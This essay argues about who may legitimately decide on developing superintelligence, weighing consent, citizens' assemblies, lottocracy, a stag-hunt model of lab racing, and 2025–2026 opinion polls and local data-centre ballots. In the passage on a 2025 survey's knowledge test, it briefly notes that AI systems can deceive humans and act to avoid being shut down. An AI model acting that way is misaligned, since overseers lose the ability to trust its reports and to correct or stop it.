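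Hansson's account also shows that it makes sense for the public to authorise a system of rules that individuals may act within, rather than each risky act. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission before each journey, but in a democracy pedestrians help elect the legislators who set speed limits, require licences and insurance, and decide who pays after a crash. Likewise, an AI company wouldn't need everyone's consent before training a model if it were working within a fair system that the people at risk had a share in making. No such system exists for the risks of superintelligence. The argument from risk therefore supports a demand to create that system first, though not a veto for everyone.

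### What voters shouldn't decide

Giving everyone a say can also threaten freedom. The blogger Andy Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If residents vote on every building, the mosque will probably lose. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, he contrasts this kind of democracy, which imposes the majority's values on everyone, with a pluralist kind that lets people with very different beliefs live together. Goodin's global democracy has limits too, since he thinks no majority can legitimately vote for torture or genocide. The reasons for counting people's votes, he argues, are also reasons not to treat them that way.

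Masley sees the same danger when people call AI undemocratic because most of the public dislikes it. If a quarter of the population likes a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, Masley thinks those who hate it shouldn't be able to ban it for that reason alone. Masley also doesn't want voters to choose a chatbot's opinions. A model that matched the average American would give uncertain answers about evolution, and polls show that more Americans have a favourable view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, than an unfavourable one. Masley would rather have many models with different outlooks, and doesn't think it unjust that the Taliban have no influence over a private company's product.

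This is a strong objection to a public vote on everything AI companies do. But Masley thinks people should have democratic control over huge risks "that citizens never signed up for", just as they should over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons. If AI came to run all of society, he would also reconsider whether the Taliban should have a say.

The exception makes sense because pluralism works by letting people who disagree live differently. Catholics can walk past the mosque, and people who hate chatbots can mostly avoid them. But if one person would accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for faster cures and another wouldn't, one of them will have to live with the other's choice, so they need a fair way to decide together.

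Frontier AI therefore involves both private and public decisions. A chatbot's tone, most of its opinions and most new releases are private choices, within laws that apply to everyone. The pace of progress towards superintelligence is a public matter, and so is the release of a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. A model's values would also become a public matter if governments or courts came to rely on that one model for important decisions. The companies can't be the only judges of which choices are private, since they gain by calling a risky choice private. Statements by some of their leaders also make that label hard to defend. According to Truthdig, Elon Musk puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 20%.

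### A world without an electorate

Even if every government accepted that superintelligence needed the agreement of the people it would affect, no existing body could give that agreement. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. If a narrow majority of them had voted to approve superintelligence, about 1% of the world's people would have agreed to a risk that everyone would run. In a worldwide vote, people in India and China would hold about a third of the ballots, and many voters would live under governments that don't allow free elections.

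Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, wants strong democratic control over AI but would rely mainly on states, which can enforce laws and are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote. The paper also argues that it is hard to tell whom a particular system affects and how much, and that separate votes on thousands of systems would cost too much. These last two problems matter less for superintelligence, because building it would be one decision with obvious effects on everybody. But states would still be very unlikely to let foreigners vote on it.

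Even if the view demands the impossible, it doesn't follow that those who are able to decide should go ahead. They may deal with an emergency, but that gives them no right to set the longer-term course, just as a passenger who grabs the wheel when a bus driver faints gains no right to choose the destination.

Partial remedies are available. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote, for example through a right to speak or laws that make decision-makers examine how their choices affect others. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) allows for a public say through elected or other representatives and through open consultation. Most of these remedies would be inputs in Lazar and Pascal's sense. A treaty could go further by making the end of a ban depend on the votes of countries that have no AI laboratory. This would fall far short of Goodin's global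 democracy, but it would give Kenyans a share of control over the decision, provided they could vote out the government that cast Kenya's vote.

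## The view that a random sample can decide for everyone

Organisers could choose a few hundred people from around the world by lot, pay them to study a question about AI for several weeks, and let them answer it for everyone else, since nobody can hold a fair worldwide election. Political theorists call selection by lot sortition. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and many countries still choose jurors by lot. The usual modern form is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen largely by lot that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. On this view, most people can safely stay out of a decision as long as people like them take part.

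### How a lot changes the incentives

A vote that might cut the voter's own risk of death by one percentage point was worth about one cent to that voter, because it had only a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election. Suppose 101 people drawn by lot make the same choice instead. If each of the other 100 members is as likely to vote one way as the other, they will split evenly about 8% of the time. An informed vote is then worth

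$100,000 × 0.08 = $8,000

to the member who casts it. If each of the others has a 60% chance of voting the same way, a tie is less likely, but the vote is still worth about $1,000. Even a thoroughly selfish member therefore has a good reason to read the briefing papers.

A random sample can also study the question at a much lower total cost. If 260 million American adults each spent ten hours on AI policy, at $20 an hour, the cost would be $52 billion. At the same rate, 101 people could each spend a hundred hours on it for about $200,000, and they would probably understand it better.

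Random selection also keeps out most people with a special interest. An assembly of 1,000 drawn from the world's six billion adults would have less than a 0.5% chance of including anyone who works at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. For the same reason, almost none of its members would know how to train a frontier model, so they would have to learn from witnesses.

### What the sampling arithmetic guarantees

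When opinion is fairly evenly divided, about 95% of random samples of *n* people will come within

98/√*n* percentage points

of the true figure. This margin is about 10 points for 100 people, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many people. The size of the population makes almost no difference, so 1,000 people can represent the world as accurately as they can represent Belgium.

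A margin of error of 10 points is uncomfortably large for a body that makes decisions. If 55% of the public would favour a plan after studying it, an assembly of 100 randomly chosen people has nearly a one in five chance of failing to produce a majority for it. For an assembly of 1,000, the chance is about one in a thousand.

Small samples can also leave groups out. Kenyans are about 0.7% of the world's population, so an assembly of 100 people drawn at random from the whole world has about an even chance of including no Kenyans. Organisers prevent this by stratifying, which means dividing the population by features such as region, age, sex and education and filling places from each group in proportion. Stratifying guarantees that these groups are present, but it does less to narrow the margin of error. If 70% of younger people and 30% of older people favoured a plan, and each made up half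 the population, stratifying by age would cut the margin for 100 people only from 9.8 points to 9.0.

Most people invited to an assembly decline, and stratifying the sample cannot change that. Suppose half the public is worried about AI, and 8% of worried people agree to attend but only 4% of the rest. Two thirds of the volunteers will then be worried. A larger assembly would reduce the margin of error but not this bias. Organisers can ask volunteers how worried they are and balance the group on that basis, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with concern about climate change. But they cannot balance it for willingness to attend, because all the volunteers are willing.

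Excluded people will gladly accept an invitation to join the sample, but many indifferent or resigned people will not. This is a serious problem for a method meant to solve abstention. Offering pay and childcare helps, and compulsory service, like jury duty, would help more, but no one could impose it on the whole world.

The arithmetic also covers only the views that members arrive with. Once they start talking, a misleading briefing or one very persuasive speaker can shift all their views in the same direction, and adding members doesn't reduce that error. Ten separate assemblies of 100, with briefings from different organisers, would reveal more about this error than a single assembly of 1,000.

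### Information, advice and decisions

The political scientist James Fishkin makes the most modest claim for a random sample, that it can show what the public would think if it were informed. He first proposed the "deliberative poll" in *The Atlantic Monthly* in 1988, according to Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation. He starts from rational ignorance. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Deliberative Polling®* explains that, because of this ignorance, ordinary polls measure people's impressions of headlines. A deliberative poll first surveys a random sample. The members then read balanced briefings, talk in small groups, question experts and politicians, and answer the original questions again. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* says that the changes in their answers represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the chance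 to become better informed and more engaged.

That is a claim about a hypothetical public, so Dworkin's point about hypothetical contracts applies to it. An informed sample's approval of a plan is evidence that the plan is acceptable, but nobody outside the room has agreed to anything. The result also depends on who writes the briefings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would write very different ones about the danger of extinction, and a fair organiser would have to include both.

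In *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012), Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argue that people who haven't studied an issue can treat a minipublic as a trusted adviser. A minipublic is any small group meant to mirror the public, including a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll. They argue it can also guide officials on new technologies, about which most of the public has yet to form a view. Warren and Gastil develop the idea of a trusted adviser, starting from the fact that even the most attentive citizen can't follow most of the decisions that affect them. Oregon has tried a similar approach, in which a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot measure and writes a page of findings that the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

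Such an adviser is probably less likely than the experts in the swing voter's curse to want something different from everyone else (a lower *q*). The members of a minipublic know less than the engineers at an AI company, but their jobs and savings are much more like other people's. A voter can also ignore their advice, which makes this claim fairly easy to accept.

Landemore and the philosopher Alexander Guerrero claim that a random sample can decide for everyone. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore proposes a legislature chosen by lot, partly because she thinks a group of ordinary people who think differently can solve problems better than experts who think alike. Guerrero calls his system "lottocracy". As Slater (2025) describes it in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, each area of policy, such as farming or defence, would have its own legislature of about 300 people. Members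 would serve for three years, with 100 replaced each year. They would be well paid and could call in experts.

Guerrero's main argument is that a lottocratic legislature would be less prone to what he calls capture. A rich company may find it worthwhile to win over a rising politician, who could influence many subjects for decades, but a member of a lottocratic legislature has only one vote in 300, on one subject, for three years. Slater reports the philosopher Lachlan Umbers's objection that the company could spend its money on the experts instead, and that inexperienced members might be easier to mislead. This objection is especially strong for AI, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

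Slater's own objection would apply even if a lottocracy always chose well. If an assistant buys new office furniture without asking, the employer has a complaint, even if they would have ordered the same desks the next day. Slater also imagines an AI called Landru that writes better laws than any politician and follows public opinion more closely. If good results and responsiveness were all that mattered, people should let Landru rule. Slater thinks something would still be missing, because the public would never have authorised the laws.

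The best reply is that a country could authorise the whole system in advance, perhaps by referendum. Slater accepts that an assistant does no wrong by making such decisions if the employer has told the assistant to make them, although the employer may still feel left out. This reply seems fairly strong for a single country, but an AI company that invites 1,000 people to a video call has no such authority to pass on to them.

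### Landemore's consultation through chatbots

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made the case for sortition in AI when ChatGPT was seven months old. In August 2026, Landemore wrote that a worldwide series of in-person assemblies would still be best, but there might not be time. She proposed starting with the chatbots people already use, because they are in two-way contact with more people at once than any government has ever been.

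Her plan has three tiers:

- Within months, AI models would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want the technology to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI and show where regions disagree.
- People from around the world would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators, and correct it.
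- Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would not legally bind governments or companies. Campaigners could still cite it, and anyone who ignored it might lose access to joint safety research or chip-sharing arrangements.

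Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may be unrepresentative and that a few companies would control the models that summarise their answers. She cites *The Economist*'s comparison of 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries, in which some models were more secular or individualist than any society. She defends the plan by arguing that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again.

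The first tier is not a random sample, and its size can't make up for this. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received 2.4 million replies to its election poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had found many of its readers' names in telephone directories and lists of car owners, and those who replied were not typical even of those lists. Suppose 70% of a billion chatbot users supported rapid AI development, but only 40% of the other seven-eighths of humanity did. The consultation would show 70% support when the true figure was about 44%. A random sample of 1,000 would usually come within 3 points of the true figure.

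The early constitutions are an awkward precedent, because the people they excluded had to fight for generations to change them. The plan is more convincing if the first tier only collects ideas and objections, and random samples then decide how much weight to give them. Landemore's later tiers could do this. Meta has already had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality in small online groups.

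Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. If public bodies can't supervise it, AI companies would be running a consultation about who should govern them.

### A witness for the stag hunt

In September, Landemore and Tang proposed a more ambitious job for a global assembly, which was to help rivals slow down together even when they don't trust one another. They think the race with China is American laboratories' best excuse for continuing to race one another, because anyone who proposes binding rules is told that China will win.

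Whether an assembly can help depends on what the racers want. Suppose a laboratory values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 6 | 4 |

This is a stag hunt, because slowing down is best if the rival slows down too. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better whenever *p* is above one half. Each laboratory needs only enough confidence that the others will slow down, so no world government has to force them to.

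The more rivals a laboratory has, the less confident it can be that all of them will keep their word. With five rivals, each 80% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all five will is only 33%. Each would have to be about 87% likely to keep its word for that chance to reach one half.

Landemore and Tang say that confidence requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the danger thresholds themselves, which would hardly reassure a competitor, let alone the Chinese government. Landemore and Tang propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

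Their argument fails if the best outcome for a side is to win alone. If the 6 in the table is changed to 12, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no amount of reassurance helps. Someone who thinks superintelligence is safe and expects the winner to dominate the century might well rank winning alone first. In that case an assembly could help only by making it politically damaging to race, and credibility alone would not be enough to do that.

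It is also unclear why the witness should be a random sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors check nuclear sites and aren't chosen by lot, and 1,000 ordinary people couldn't tell whether a data centre was secretly training a model. China's government could also pressure Chinese members through their families, so the US government might not trust those members.

An assembly is better suited to deciding what the inspectors should enforce. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that citizens say how much risk society should accept, set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and afterwards judge whether those officials behaved properly. Experts would work out what had gone wrong inside a model, since that takes specialised knowledge and has to happen quickly. In a stag hunt, an assembly might also help by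 setting a pace that neither Washington nor Beijing had proposed, so each could accept it without giving in to the other.

### Lafont and blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who favours public deliberation, makes the best-known objection to letting minipublics decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws as reasonable, and that this requires persuading them. An assembly persuades its members and then expects everyone else to go along, which Lafont calls blind deference. She argues, in effect, that if people may obey a group without being persuaded, they might as well obey experts, who know more.

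Defenders of assemblies usually answer that the members are like everyone else. Lafont replies that deliberation is meant to change the members, so afterwards they are no longer like everyone else. For example, a Kenyan nurse might oppose faster AI development, while a global assembly studies the subject and supports it by 65% to 35%. If she resembles the members in general, there is a 65% chance that she would have agreed with the majority. But she may have more in common with the minority, and if the two sides differed over values rather than facts, the majority has given her no reason to change her mind. The assembly could publish how its Kenyan members voted, but a group of 1,000 would include only about seven.

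One reply is that people can check an assembly before deferring to it. The nurse can find out who paid for it, who wrote the briefings and whether critics had enough time to speak. She can also look at the size of the majority. A shift from an even split to 95% in favour should worry her more than a vote of 52%. This is sound advice for a careful citizen, though few people may take it. *Do voters trust deliberative minipublics*, a set of survey experiments in three American states, found that describing a panel's design did not make respondents see it as more legitimate.

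Lafont's comparison with experts can also support deferring to an assembly. People already defer to doctors, newspapers and parties because they have no time to do otherwise, so it matters whom they defer to. Experts know more than an assembly, but they may want something different from what the public wants. The nurse should listen to virologists about what a model can do, but she has more reason to listen to an assembly about how much danger to accept.

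These replies are a much better defense of an assembly that advises than of one that makes laws, since the nurse can reject advice. Holding a referendum after the assembly would largely meet both Lafont's and Slater's objections, because the assembly would have to persuade the voters. Ireland has used this combination, but no one can hold such a referendum for the whole world. A referendum also brings back the problem that assemblies were meant to avoid, since most voters have little reason to study the question, though a short report from people like themselves is easier to study than the whole subject.

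### Farrell and the missing politics

Lafont objects that an assembly leaves out the public's reasoning, while the political scientist Henry Farrell objects in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that it leaves out power. Drawing on a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han, he argues that real democracy consists of organised groups struggling over power and resources. At its best, democracy keeps that struggle peaceful and produces some fairness and some good policies. Citizens' assemblies promise what he and Han call democracy without the politics, in which strangers politely exchange reasons and then go home.

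Farrell's example is OpenAI's 2023 programme, which funded ten teams to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The company wanted representative groups to discuss questions such as when a chatbot should criticise public figures, which the laboratories find troublesome and would be glad to pass on to someone else. The call for proposals didn't cover decisions about who releases new models or who gets the money, and the results weren't binding.

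Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, has made similar criticisms from inside the movement. According to *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she also complained that some of the companies' exercises filtered out people who knew nothing about AI. That defeats the purpose of a random sample, because those people most need someone to represent them.

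Farrell uses Hanna Pitkin's work to explain why a random sample has no authority to act for the public, and why the public can't hold it to account. The sample represents the public only as a map represents a country, by giving accurate information about it. An assembly's members return to private life before most people have heard what they decided, whereas a trade union is still there the following year and can call a strike if an employer breaks its promises.

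David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the kind of politics that Farrell and Han prefer. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about ten years over the formula that allocates kidneys for transplant in the United States. Their interests conflicted, but they kept meeting, and most of them eventually accepted a compromise.

But people with kidney disease know they have it, and doctors and charities help them organise. Most of the people whom AI will affect belong to no group that campaigns about it. Organised conflict would mostly involve people who are already engaged, and the companies would have the most money. Ten years is also a long time in AI. Farrell shows why assemblies can't replace parties and unions, but he doesn't offer the bus driver in Lagos much of an alternative to assemblies.

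*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes combining elections with random selection. Elected legislators would write competing bills, and parties, unions and companies would fight over what went into them. Large random juries, whose members have no career at stake, would then choose between the bills.

Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have also suggested adding a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world to OpenAI's appointed board, or replacing the board's members with it, according to Democracy Without Borders. This would meet Farrell's complaint about money and release, because an assembly with the board's full powers could dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model, even if the refusal cost investors billions of dollars.

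## Whether people who stay out agree with those who decide

Treating silence as consent or abstention as delegation is harder to defend if the people who stay out want something different from what the engaged minority chooses. Polls are the most direct evidence of what those who stay out want.

The public can't agree with the whole engaged minority, because the minority's members disagree with one another. The four chief executives' call of 12 September 2026 for a slower pace conflicted with the White House accord of 29 September. A useful comparison of the public's views with the minority's has to take one decision at a time.

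### Opinion on the pace and the rules

Between those two dates, from 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel that NORC recruits at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Most Democrats (76%) and most Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. On this question, most Americans were closer to the four chief executives than to the accord.

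The accord also leaves companies to police themselves. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. If those figures still held in September, the accord's signatories chose an arrangement that about a quarter of likely voters preferred.

The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The firm defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of the respondents, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

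Several organisations that pay for polls on AI also want more regulation, so their questions may be biased. But Fox News, using one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, got a similar answer from 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December 2025. In that poll, 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

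Americans expect AI to do good in some areas and harm in others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one from February to March and the other from June to July. In the first, 57% expected AI to have a good effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% expected a bad one. In the second, 69% expected a bad effect on privacy, and 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone can hold all these opinions and still use ChatGPT every day, so a company would learn very little about these opinions by counting its users.

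### Strong opinions and low priority

Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with other issues. AI has had low salience even among people with alarming beliefs about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine *The Argument* between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

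A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with 6% of all voters, so this belief made almost no difference to how people ranked AI.

Perhaps many of the people who said extinction was likely didn't believe it. Saying so in a survey has no consequences for them, and they may only mean that AI worries them. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion in the United States, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans.

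Distrust of politicians may also explain some of it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. A voter who expects a catastrophe but thinks no candidate would prevent it has a good reason to vote on other issues, such as grocery prices.

Voters also give AI low priority in other polls. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a September 2026 survey of 1,502 registered voters. The survey was for a group launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had lost a congressional primary after an AI industry campaign against him. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI, yet they ranked AI last of 13 issues. If the question named billionaires as the alternative, it made the public an easy choice.

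However, AI is becoming a higher priority for Americans. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, which presents early 2026 findings from a firm that tests messages for Democrats, placed AI 29th of 39 issues but reported that its importance had risen more than any other issue's. The best measure of the change is in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project that repeatedly asked Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, though far behind inflation, which 61% chose.

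Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast but cares more about rent and healthcare will probably say nothing about AI, and a defender of consent by default would count that silence as agreement. Delegation is a slightly better justification for letting the minority decide. Saunders argued that people who care little about a decision may reasonably leave it to people who care more. But these polls measure how AI ranks against other worries, and someone with urgent bills may rank AI low and still have as much to lose from it as anyone else.

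### Whom people want in charge

Navigator also asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Of those asked, 48% chose independent experts outside the government and the AI industry, and a third chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of people trusted none of the options.

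A Fox News poll ten months earlier had put the tech industry first, probably because of the options it offered. Voters split between the industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), and about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Those answers add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for the most popular option, independent experts. People who wanted the government in charge also had to divide their votes between three options.

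The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, paid for a longer survey. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop AI that matches or exceeds human experts, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing it in fourth place.

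These answers are some of the best evidence for the delegation view, since many people want experts to take charge. But they want experts who don't work for the companies. An engineer at OpenAI and a virologist at a university may both know far more than a voter, but only the virologist fits the description that 48% chose. The answers also fall short of full delegation, because respondents couldn't name a particular expert, set terms or take the decision back.

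People could consistently want both the public to decide and experts to be in charge if they have in mind something like Tucker's division of work between legislators and an independent agency. None of these polls included a question about such a division, so it isn't clear how many people do.

### How firm the answers are

It is rational for most people not to study AI, so some of them may make up an opinion when a pollster calls. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed their answers, in no particular direction, on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. There were so many changes that Converse concluded that only a minority had real opinions and the rest were in effect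 answering at random.

In the simplest version of Converse's model, some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random each time. The correlation between two rounds of answers is then about equal to the share of people with fixed opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. Their answers had a correlation of 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on new data centres in their area. Under this model, a little over half had fixed opinions.

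That is probably too pessimistic. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was only 0.66, even though that question has a true answer for everyone. Opinions about AI's effect on the country were therefore about as steady as people's reports of their own habits. Some people also changed their minds. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 percentage points among those interviewed twice, and random answering would not produce such a large shift in one direction.

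Random answers can't explain the majority in the AP-NORC poll either. People answering at random would choose "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" equally often. Only 8% chose "too slow", so at most about 24% of the sample could have answered at random. If that 24% were removed, "too fast" would have 56 of the remaining 73 percentage points, or 77%.

People who make up an answer to a survey question seldom choose at random, and often take a cue from the wording. Blue Rose Research asked about optimism in two ways. When it asked about the "long-term impact" of AI on society as a whole, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The answers differed so much between the two wordings that neither pair of numbers is a sound basis for an argument.

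The AI Policy Institute tested how the alternatives affected voters' answers by having them choose between two policies at a time. One of the policies was a ban on more powerful AI systems until research proved them safe.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
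| Ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| No local data centres | Local data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centres | Local data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Voters as a group preferred standards to a ban and a ban to nothing, so a campaigner could truthfully report that 63% would choose a ban and an opponent that only 21% would, depending on the alternatives offered. Support for federal oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight differently worded questions. The sample came from online panels that people volunteer to join, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but majority support across all eight wordings is unlikely to be an effect of phrasing.

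Taken with the other polls, this suggests that most Americans fairly firmly prefer more caution and regulation, but hold opinions about particular policies much less firmly. A company could not infer from the polls that the public wants it to stop training models, and it would have even less reason to infer that the public is content with the present arrangement.

### Whether attentive people want something else

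Even a majority could mislead if people who follow AI and people who ignore it wanted different things. Political scientists have studied this problem in ordinary politics. In *Who Votes?* (1980), Raymond Wolfinger and Steven Rosenstone found that American voters had almost the same policy opinions as citizens as a whole, though voters were richer and better educated.

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady studied more demanding kinds of activity, such as contacting officials and giving money. They found that activists differed from other people more in their circumstances than in their opinions. Americans who relied on benefits for the poor, for instance, were much less active than pensioners, so officials heard less about their needs. They also gave three reasons why people don't take part: they can't, they don't want to, or nobody asked them,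 and the third applies to most decisions about frontier AI.

This finding suggests that an opinion poll could miss an important difference between people who take part and people who stay out. A freelance translator and an engineer might both tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation, even if the translator is worried about lost income and the engineer about testing. If only the engineer speaks to a legislator, the law may contain careful rules on testing and not address lost income.

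Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey tested people on what current AI systems can do and divided them into high scorers (24%), moderate scorers (61%) and low scorers (15%). High scorers were more worried, with 79% saying the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. When asked who should decide about such AI, low scorers most often chose the companies developing it, while high scorers most often chose international scientific organisations.

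The people who knew least about AI were the most willing to leave the matter to companies. This seems to support the delegation view, but it also suggests that they would be less willing if they knew more. The test may have exaggerated the difference, because people scored points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down, and knowing those things gives them more reason to worry. There were also only about 300 low scorers.

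The result is different when people rate their own knowledge of AI. Among those who called it advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of the low scorers. People who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported it most, at 52%, although even more of them supported heavily regulated development. Apparently many supported both when they could rate each approach separately. This group is the closest these polls come to the engaged minority, but few of them can have worked at a frontier laboratory.

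How often people use AI affects their expectations of it more than their view of regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 71% of the non-users and 63% of the heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Similarly, the AI Policy Institute found that 76% of people who had not voted in 2024, or had voted for a minor candidate, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, compared with 84% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters.

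On the broad question of regulation, Americans who don't follow AI closely seem to want much the same as those who do, though a little less strongly. There is no sign of a silent majority that is happy with how things are going. But polls miss people who won't answer them, and those people are probably even less interested in AI than the inattentive people who respond.

### What people did with a vote

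On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten American states held 41 votes on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counted 40 results against the data centres. Voters approved 27 limits, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Nine of the 41 votes were only advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra reviews of industrial developments.

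Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that 77% of voters on these measures opposed the data centres. On this subject, at least, the votes were close to earlier polls. In the Annenberg summer survey, 61% opposed new data centres in their area and 14% supported them, so opponents made up about 81% of people who took a side. The AI Policy Institute's poll, which offered a choice between no data centres and unregulated ones, put opposition at 73%.

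More than half of the measures began with petitions from citizens, so campaigners had already found plenty of local support. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes an Ohio group, Conserve Ohio, that backed changes to the charters of ten towns and won in all ten. The results therefore don't show what a typical American town would do. But national polls found similar figures, so these towns probably weren't very unusual.

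The votes are a real example of the free ballot that an official might bring to people who take no part. Before 2026, residents of these towns who opposed the local data centre might have looked indifferent or resigned. Once they could vote to stop it, many turned out to have been excluded. Anyone who had taken their silence as consent a year earlier would have been badly wrong.

The congressional elections on the same day conveyed much less about voters' views on data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Most Republicans opposed having one in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters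 named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. A Republican who disliked data centres but wanted a Republican Congress could not express both opinions with one vote for a candidate.

### Why a data centre is a poor substitute for frontier AI

Voters had many reasons to reject a data centre, whatever its computers would do. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Mahoney quotes an organiser in northern Florida who heard about utility bills at almost every door. Data centres also run social media and streaming television, and some residents would probably have opposed a cement works just as strongly.

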